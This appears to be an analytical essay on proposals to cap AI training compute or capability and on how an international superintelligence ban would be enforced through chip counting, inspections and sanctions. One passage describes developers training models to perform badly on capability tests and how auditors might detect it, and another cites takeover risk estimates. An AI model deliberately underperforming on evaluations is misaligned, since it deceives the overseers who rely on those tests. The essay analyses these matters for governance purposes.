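Because ability is hard to define in law, many proposals rely on a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train one model. In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gives the usual reasons. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, but the chips that advanced AI needs are scarce, expensive and extremely hard to make, so a government can track them with the help of a few large companies. A developer can also calculate a planned model's training compute in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

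The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For a language model, the standard estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the network, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. To make a prediction for each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

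Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. In April 2024, Meta released a version of Llama 3 of roughly this size with open weights.

The cap of 10²⁴ comes from a treaty that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and the researcher Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. The treaty would have forbidden countries to develop, possess or use any model above that level, for civilian or military purposes. Leahy did not write this draft or *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's later plan, and he and Alfour do not name a cap in their 2026 article. Other proposals use different thresholds. A 2025 Senate bill, for example, defines an advanced system using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

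| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | 10²¹ | Regulation and compulsory safeguards |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause, then a federal charter |
| 2025 Senate bill | 10²⁶ | The system counts as advanced AI |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁵ | Compulsory reporting |
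| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |

Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than Miotti and Wasil's, largely because it has a different purpose. Their draft treaty would prohibit human-level AI as well as superintelligence. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and would restrain AGI mainly by making developers liable for harm and requiring licences.

### Better algorithms and other ways around a cap

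As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed cap gets weaker every year. Leahy and Alfour report that training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally, and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. They use this as an argument against the data-centre ban, but it applies equally to a compute cap, including a global one.

The change they call a more than five-hundredfold gain in training efficiency is a fall in price, which combines better methods with cheaper hardware. Only better methods weaken a cap measured in FLOP. Cheaper chips let more people reach the limit but don't make a model trained at the limit more capable.

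A 590-fold fall over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared is about 2.5-fold a year, or 15-fold over three years. As a rough estimate, if better methods caused the whole fall, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would in three years allow a model that would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. That is above the level at which Sanders and Casar would impose their pause. If methods and hardware contributed equally, the cap would allow a model that would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so progress on the largest models may be faster or slower. It could also speed up as AI does more of the research.

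A cap on training compute would also miss the compute a company uses after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if many copies of it work together. A company could therefore train a model to just below the cap and make up the difference by using more compute to run it. Aguirre would count all the compute that goes into a model's output, and would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Small models could still run very fast under that limit. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 70 billion parameters could produce about 700 million tokens a second.

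A developer might also spread a training run over many sites. This doesn't reduce the total number of operations, so the run would still be illegal, but it would be harder to notice because no single site would have to look unusual. This approach would also get around any rule that limited only the size of each data centre.

The obvious way to account for better algorithms is to lower the cap over time. Miotti and Wasil expected this to be necessary. Their draft describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies and requires member countries to review the upper one at least once a year. Under the 2025 Senate bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system for Congress to approve.

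The drawback of lowering the cap is that, as chips get faster, it would bring smaller and smaller groups of them under control. Aguirre concedes that the rules might eventually reach individual chips, and that the amount of compute could become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate by risk or capability. He defends caps mainly because they would gain time. Patel reports that Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would make any cap last longer, but governments could not monitor algorithmic progress by counting, as they can with chips.

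### Capping capability instead

Some people close to the industry now want to limit AI systems' abilities directly. In October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, said it might be necessary to restrict how intelligent future systems can become. Newton (2026) pointed out in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that this could amount to a ban on superhuman AI, although the speakers gave few details.

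The AI Futures Project has worked out some of those details, in response to a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. One proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This targets recursive self-improvement, the process Leahy fears most. Auditors would need to know when a model finished training and whether the company was using it for AI research, but nobody would have to measure its intelligence. A more complicated version would replace the nine-month requirement with a maximum score on a capability index.

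Another proposal divides a company's compute by purpose. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Publication matters because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that had to share its results with competitors would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

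Any rule based on measured ability gives developers a reason to cheat by training a model to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by searching the company's research records for signs of the cheating.

The companies should not judge the results themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), written for ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that decided whether its models had crossed dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

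Most of these measures would slow the development of superintelligence without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal would have outside assessors keep each company's risk below a set maximum. In its worked example, this reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, with an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. Leahy could hardly accept that much risk, since he wants developers to prove their systems are safe, as designers of nuclear reactors do.

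A fixed ceiling on capability would come closer to what he wants. If governments set it well below superintelligence, they could enforce the ban without recognising superintelligence when it arrived. A compute cap would still be useful because it can stop a training run before it starts. Capability tests can then catch models that stay under the cap but exceed the ceiling because of better algorithms. But Newton's warning applies to both limits. They require means of enforcement that don't yet exist, and no company or country can impose them alone.

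## How an international ban would be enforced

A ban in one country would leave other countries free to build superintelligence, so Leahy's plan depends on a treaty. He wants a "trust-but-verify" regime, in which members promise not to build it and can check whether the others comply.

### What Leahy has specified

The plan has five steps. Each country outlaws superintelligence at home. An agreement then limits precursors, such as chips and data centres, once enough countries have joined. Members inspect one another, and violators face penalties. If these measures fail, states keep a right to defend themselves against a country that pursues superintelligence.

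Leahy's proposal is clearest on enforcement within a country. He told a Senate of Canada committee that even attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal, and that only law enforcement and the military have the force to stop it.

The conditional agreement is vaguer. Leahy and Alfour say its limits should start when a "critical mass" of countries has joined, but they do not say how many or which ones. A simple count would not work, because a hundred countries could join while the United States and China carried on without limits. Leahy told the senators he hoped to start with American allies, such as Canada and the EU, and then bring in potentially hostile nations. If the limits took effect before China joined, the countries that had joined would be making the kind of one-sided sacrifice that he and Alfour oppose.

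Leahy and Alfour also suggest penalties such as export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size. They suggest sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economies or let general-purpose AI into the command of their armed forces. They don't say how much automation would bring a penalty, and the penalty could fall on uses of AI that Leahy otherwise welcomes.

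Neither of them has described a method of inspection. Alfour came closest when he told the Canadian House of Commons committee that every data centre should have "stop buttons and kill switches". An MP also asked about an international off-switch proposed by Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bourgon, who appears in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, wanted governments to build the technical and legal means for a coordinated shutdown because a shutdown itself was not yet politically feasible.

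Leahy saw value in such proposals, though more for political than technical reasons. He once asked someone at a large technology company whether it could turn off all its servers, and was told it could not, because nobody there knew where they all were. But he warned against waiting until a superintelligence appeared before shutting systems down, since people might not recognise it in time.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis wrote the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which some websites credit to Leahy. They proposed a joint international project to develop advanced AI, rather than a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence.

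### Whether rivals would carry on

Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of the treaty. He feared that Canada's adversaries would advance while Canada had not developed the tools to defend itself. Leahy answers this kind of objection by arguing that superintelligence defeats whoever builds it, and he told the Canadian House of Commons committee that "there is no winning, ultimately."

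Whether that answer works depends on what governments believe. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence:

| What happens | Both governments think nobody can control it | A thinks nobody can control it, but B thinks B can |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | Both expect to stay safe | Both expect to stay safe |
| Only A builds | Both expect to lose | Both expect to lose |
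| Only B builds | Both expect to lose | A expects to lose, B expects to win |
| Both build | Both expect to lose | A expects to lose, B expects a chance of winning |

If both governments share Leahy's view, neither can gain by building superintelligence. They would still need inspections, because a government that felt sure its rival was building it would have nothing more to lose by building it too.

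If B thinks it can control superintelligence and would rather win than stay level, it expects to do better by building, whether or not A builds. A cannot protect itself by joining the race, since it expects everyone to lose. It can only change B's mind, make building worse for B than holding back, or stop B by force. This case is closer to the present situation, in which the companies say they can build superintelligence safely and the American president's science adviser has dismissed the existential risk. Leahy's reply to Barrett's objection therefore describes what governments would do if he had already persuaded them.

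Even governments that agreed with him would keep racing to build precursors. Alfour conceded to the MPs that before superintelligence "there is an actual race", because a country that can still steer its AI gains a lot from making it stronger. Two governments that feared superintelligence could still compete to build the most powerful system short of it, without knowing where the line was. The ban would therefore have to rely mainly on its limits on precursors.

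The gap between the United States and China in AI is small enough to worry both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

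Scher and colleagues at MIRI also wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The two had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, on restricting AI control over nuclear weapons, and the MIRI researchers sketch a way to build on it. The governments would first make joint declarations, then share the locations of data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only then accept binding limits. Arms control has usually developed in gradual steps like these, but the process is slow. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, far longer than Leahy thinks is left.

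Laidlaw, who doubted that governments would coordinate on this scale, told the senators that the closest alternative was a partnership among like-minded countries with compatible laws. Such a partnership might hold companies responsible for the harm they cause, but it would not bind China, so it could not enforce a worldwide ban.

### What inspectors could count

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed design for inspections. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

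Inspectors would mostly count chips. The draft measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters.

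The MIRI researchers chose the limit of 16 by weighing how fast a cluster could break the cap against how hard it would be to find. Their figures assume that the chips run at half their top speed:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Becoming difficult |
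| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

Outsiders can already see the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch's researchers worked largely from satellite images, and judged that one building was in operation partly because its cooling fans appeared to be turning and cars were parked outside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) write that the site has roughly 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

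However, satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. According to Epoch AI, Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At half that speed it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a forbidden run.

The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring, with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. Another method would be to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a company could still serve customers but could not train a large new model. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but the researchers think secure versions are two to five years away.

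### Whether development would move elsewhere

Senator Wilson objected that restricted companies would move to another country. Leahy responded by pointing to the alliance he hopes to build and to the right of self-defence. The chip supply is a better answer, because a company can move its staff and software quickly but can't easily replace its hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty.

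China is the main exception because it makes its own chips, but it doesn't make nearly enough. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need in large amounts, is a major bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

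The United States already restricts chip exports to China, which weakens Leahy's threat of export controls. The United States could gain more by offering to lift the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The think tank uses this estimate to argue against such sales, but the estimate also shows how much China could gain by joining a treaty that let members buy chips for monitored sites. Leahy and Alfour's article mentions penalties for countries that break the rules but no such reward for joining.

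Inspectors in China would also miss the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China this year at the equivalent of one million H100s, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. A treaty could cover those chips only if the countries that host them also joined.

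### What a country could hide

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips. Each cluster could exceed the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. So with present methods, a small secret cluster could violate the treaty but would not come close to matching the largest training runs.

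Better methods would change that, so the draft also forbids research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Such research is much harder to monitor than chips. The researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But the researchers admit that a handful of people with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

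Existing models may be an even larger gap in enforcement. When the MIRI team wrote the draft, it wasn't obvious to them that AI systems could do much to advance AI research, so they concentrated on stopping new training. If Britain's prime minister is right that AI is close to improving itself, inspectors would need to know what existing models are working on even when nobody is training a new one. The team says it is unclear how difficult that would be.

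A more basic flaw is that the United States and China could each block surprise inspections on their own territory. Every member of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve such an inspection, and those two countries would at first be the only members. The Council would also need consensus to impose penalties. Both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but the treaty would give neither country a way to resolve that suspicion.

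### Models that nobody can recall

Leahy told the MPs that a superintelligence would probably be "a computer file that can probably never be deleted". The same is true of weaker models whose weights developers have published, including those that EleutherAI released while he was there. Alfour wants limits on further releases for this reason.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but forbids modifying them with more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Even that limit would be hard to enforce, because 16 H100s would reach it in about ten weeks at the speeds the researchers assume, and nobody would have to register a cluster that small.

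None of these open models is a superintelligence, so they don't defeat the ban by themselves. But a treaty can't reduce the capabilities already available to everyone, and each stronger open model brings those capabilities closer to superintelligence. This supports Leahy's case for acting early better than any of his historical comparisons does.

### Montreal and the nuclear treaties

Leahy opened his testimony to the Canadian House of Commons committee with two agreements from 1987. In the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually ratified it. In the other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arms. Both agreements show that hostile governments can cooperate when they see a shared danger, which is a fair reply to the claim that rivalry with China rules out a deal.

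The ozone comparison is weaker on incentives. Scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and no government's military power depended on refrigerants. Superintelligence does not exist yet, experts disagree about how dangerous it would be, and its precursors make countries richer and stronger.

Nuclear arms control is a closer match because it deals with weapons that governments want. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections. At some former missile factories, inspectors could weigh every large vehicle that left and X-ray some. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer comply either. The wider treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside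 it, and North Korea left it to build its own. The world has survived these failures, but if Leahy is right, it could not survive a single failure to stop superintelligence.

Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal MP who shared Leahy's concern about the risk, pointed out that borders matter for nuclear weapons but much less for software. Leahy largely agreed. Uranium ore is bulky, he said, and centrifuges are hard to build and visible from space. Data centres share some of these advantages, but published models do not, and he acknowledged that export controls on software have had little success. The nuclear comparison therefore supports his plan for large clusters of chips but is little help with algorithms or model weights.

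### Concentrated power and the threat of war

Enforcement on this scale would give governments a great deal of power. Under the MIRI draft, officials would know where nearly all AI chips were and what they were being used for, and could track researchers' jobs. The treaty would ban teaching or publishing prohibited research. Two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would hold a veto over the whole system.

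The MIRI researchers admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Leahy can't rely on that argument, because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He and Alfour argue instead that companies could use AI short of superintelligence to seize power from governments, and they quote an AI company's chief executive warning of this. That risk is a reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't show that two governments should supervise everyone else. Limiting the governments' powers and requiring public reporting would reduce the danger of abuse, though probably less in China, where citizens have few ways to hold officials to account.

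The threat of force is the more immediate danger. Leahy told the senators that states must be willing to take defensive measures against superintelligence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. The comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended, because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it later found did not exist.

Under the MIRI draft, defence could involve sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Any such action would have to be proportionate, and the attacking country would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

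Another clause would weaken these safeguards by presuming that any unauthorised training run above the treaty's limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained an ordinary chatbot slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP could give a foreign government legal grounds to treat it as a threat to humanity, although the proportionality requirement should rule out a strike.

The researchers' main precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes there in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and a country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. The danger would be greatest when the evidence was poor, for example if one of those two powers had blocked an inspection and the other feared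 it had only weeks to act. Leahy has not said what evidence would justify an attack, or who would judge it.
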